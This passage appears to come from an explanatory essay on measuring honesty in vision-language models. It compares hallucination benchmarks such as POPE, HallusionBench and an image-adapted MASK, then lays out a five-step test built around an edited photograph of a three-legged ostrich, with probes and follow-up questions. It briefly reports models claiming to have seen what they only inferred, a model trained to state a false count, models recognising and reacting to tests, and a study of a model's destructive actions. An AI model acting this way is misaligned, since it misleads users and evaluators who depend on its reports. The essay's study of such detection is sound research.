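Most of the 28 models tested often failed to decline when they should have. Newer models have replaced them since July 2025, but the test's design has a weakness whichever models are tested. A model could recognize most questions of three of these types from their wording alone. Only the false-premise questions clearly require it to check the image, and even there it can use prior knowledge to guess that an ostrich isn't wearing a saddle. A harder question would ask about something that ostriches normally have but this one lacks, such as the colour of its tail feathers when someone has edited them out.

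Declining to answer is also an imperfect sign of honesty. A model can decline questions it could have answered, as Ahmed and colleagues' trained models did. It can also decline every unanswerable question and still claim to have counted legs it never looked at.

### Older hallucination benchmarks

Early research on hallucination in vision-language models focused on objects that models mentioned but that weren't in the picture. POPE, a test from 2023, involves asking models whether a particular object is present. The absent objects are chosen at random, because they are common across the whole image collection, or because they often appear alongside things in the picture. The last kind catches models that rely on expectations. For example, if a picture shows a fork and a plate but no knife, a model that goes by what usually appears on a table will report a knife.

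POPE no longer distinguishes models well, since even the open models that Lan and colleagues tested got nearly all its questions right. RePOPE, its successor, corrects labelling errors but uses the same kind of question.

HallusionBench, also from 2023, came closer to testing whether answers depend on the image. It has 346 images and 1,129 questions, and some of the images are edited versions of others, with edits that change the correct answer to the same question. One of its scores gives credit only if the model answers a question correctly for every version. GPT-4V, a leading model at the time, did this for 31% of the questions. Vo and colleagues' altered pictures and *CounterCount* take the same idea further. These tests measure accuracy, so a model that fails them may be either dishonest or mistaken.

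### Which tests separate which models

If we gave these tests to the six hypothetical models from the discussion of honesty, the first five would reply "I can see two legs" when shown the three-legged ostrich, although one of them represents three legs and was trained to say two.

The table includes a version of MASK adapted to pictures. MASK, the lying test mentioned earlier, compares a model's statements under pressure with its stated beliefs when there is no pressure. Anthropic still runs the text version.

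| Test | Ignores the image | Uses only the species | Registers the leg, uses the prior | Misperceives the leg | Trained to say two | Reports three legs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing image | Fails | Either | Either | Either | Either | Either |
| Unanswerable questions (MoHoBench) | Either | Either | Either | Either | Either | Either |
| Is there an ostrich? (POPE) | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
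| Legs in the ordinary picture only | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Legs in both pictures (HallusionBench, *CounterCount*) | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Statement against belief (MASK, adapted) | Passes | Passes | Probably passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |

"Either" means that the model's description doesn't determine the result. A model that ignores images will answer without one if it answers with one. The other five might decline when the image is missing, but they might not. Even the model that reports three legs could produce mirages, since Ahmed and colleagues' fine-tuning made a model both more accurate with images and more prone to invent them. Passing the missing-image test therefore rules out only the model that ignores images, and failing it rules out none of the six.

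The adapted MASK would catch the model trained to say "two" only if the question about its belief differed enough from the question whose answer training had affected. Asking whether the bird has an odd number of legs might work.

Three models can get identical results on every test in the table: the one that uses only the species, the one that registers the leg but answers from the prior, and the one that misperceives the leg. Only the third is honest, because the other two claim to have seen something they inferred. The tests measure whether the model notices that there is nothing to refer to, whether its answers carry the right information, and, in the adapted MASK, whether it says what it believes, but they don't check what a wrong answer was based on.

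### Five steps for one photograph

A researcher could find that out by varying one item. Suppose the model is shown the three-legged ostrich, is asked "How many legs does this ostrich have?", and replies, "I can see two legs." That leaves five of the six models.

The easiest step is to remove the image and ask again, which anyone who can use the model can do without any editing. If the model says there is no image, it isn't ignoring its input altogether. If it again claims to see two legs, that claim is false, but all five models remain possible. Answers vary between runs, so the researcher should repeat the question. If the model says "two" in all 20 runs, she can be fairly confident that it gives any other answer less than 14% of the time.

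Next, she replaces the ostrich with a spider and keeps the question the same, which takes little more than finding another photograph. A model that uses the picture at all should say that this isn't an ostrich, or answer "eight". A model that still answers "two" is ignoring the picture. This step also exposes a model that checks only whether an image is attached, which removing the image would not do.

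Editing the legs adds the most information. The researcher makes versions of the ostrich with one, two, three and four legs. A model reports seeing two legs in every version if it uses only the species, registers extra legs without using them, or was trained to say two. If the misperceiver overlooks one leg whenever there are more than two, it answers "one", "two", "two" and "three".

We can put this in bits. If the four versions are equally likely, a listener starts with log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty about the number of legs. The model that always says "two" removes none of it. The misperceiver says "two" half the time and each of its other answers a quarter of the time, so its answers carry

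½ log₂ 2 + ¼ log₂ 4 + ¼ log₂ 4 = 1.5 bits.

If the test had used only the two-legged and three-legged pictures, the misperceiver would have scored 0 bits, like the models that answer from the prior. The wider range of edits shows that its answers depend on the legs.

The one-legged version is harder to score because birds often stand on one leg. A model that replies "two, with one tucked up" is reasoning well, and only the reply "I can see two legs" is clearly false.

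The main difficulty with this step is the labour, because someone has to check every edited picture and make control versions like those Menzat and colleagues used, which were passed through the same editor with the legs left unchanged. A three-legged ostrich also looks like part of a test, and a model that recognizes a test may behave differently. OpenAI found signs of such recognition in Astra's reasoning on 9.6% of simulated coding tasks. Outsiders can still try edited pictures on any model that accepts images, and if the company provides token probabilities, they can also measure small shifts in the margin.

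Edits can't establish sincerity, because a model trained to leave out one leg whenever there are more than two would give the same four answers as the misperceiver. To tell them apart, the researcher has to examine the models' internal activations. She trains a probe on other altered animals and applies it to the three-legged ostrich. The probe should read "two" in the misperceiver and "three" in the model trained to leave out a leg.

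The same probe helps distinguish the three models that always said "two". It should detect no third leg in the model that uses only the species, and a count of three in the others. A researcher can then tell these others apart by altering the count in their inner state. If a model registers the leg without using it, its answers should not change. The model trained to say two may still give the same answer to the original question, but its other answers, such as whether the number of legs is odd, should change to match the new count.

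This step needs a probe for each model, a large set of labelled pictures, and either the model's weights or the developer's help. Outsiders therefore can't do it on their own with closed models. Developers can, and Anthropic has already examined Mythos Preview's inner states to study its destructive actions. Even written reasoning is often unavailable to outsiders. According to OpenAI, the evaluator Apollo Research had two days of high-volume access to a version of Astra with visible reasoning, but couldn't see GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning.

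Without access to a model's inner states, an outsider can ask follow-up questions in separate conversations and look for answers that fit three legs. This may expose the model trained to say two. It can't distinguish a model that uses only the species from one that registers the third leg without it affecting its answers, because both give the same answers. The difference matters a lot to an engineer who wants to repair the model, but less to someone judging its honesty, since both models claim to have seen what they inferred.

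Finally, the researcher asks, "How did you arrive at that number?" This takes little effort and works on any model, although someone has to sort the replies into claims to have looked, admissions that it inferred the number, and everything else. The question may prompt the model to look again and correct itself, so the researcher has to use its first answer. The reply is also another output of the model, and it is useful only when she compares it with the results of the edits. For example, "I counted them" is false if the model kept answering two however she edited the legs.

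She should also cover the legs, as suggested earlier, and check whether the model stops claiming to have counted them.
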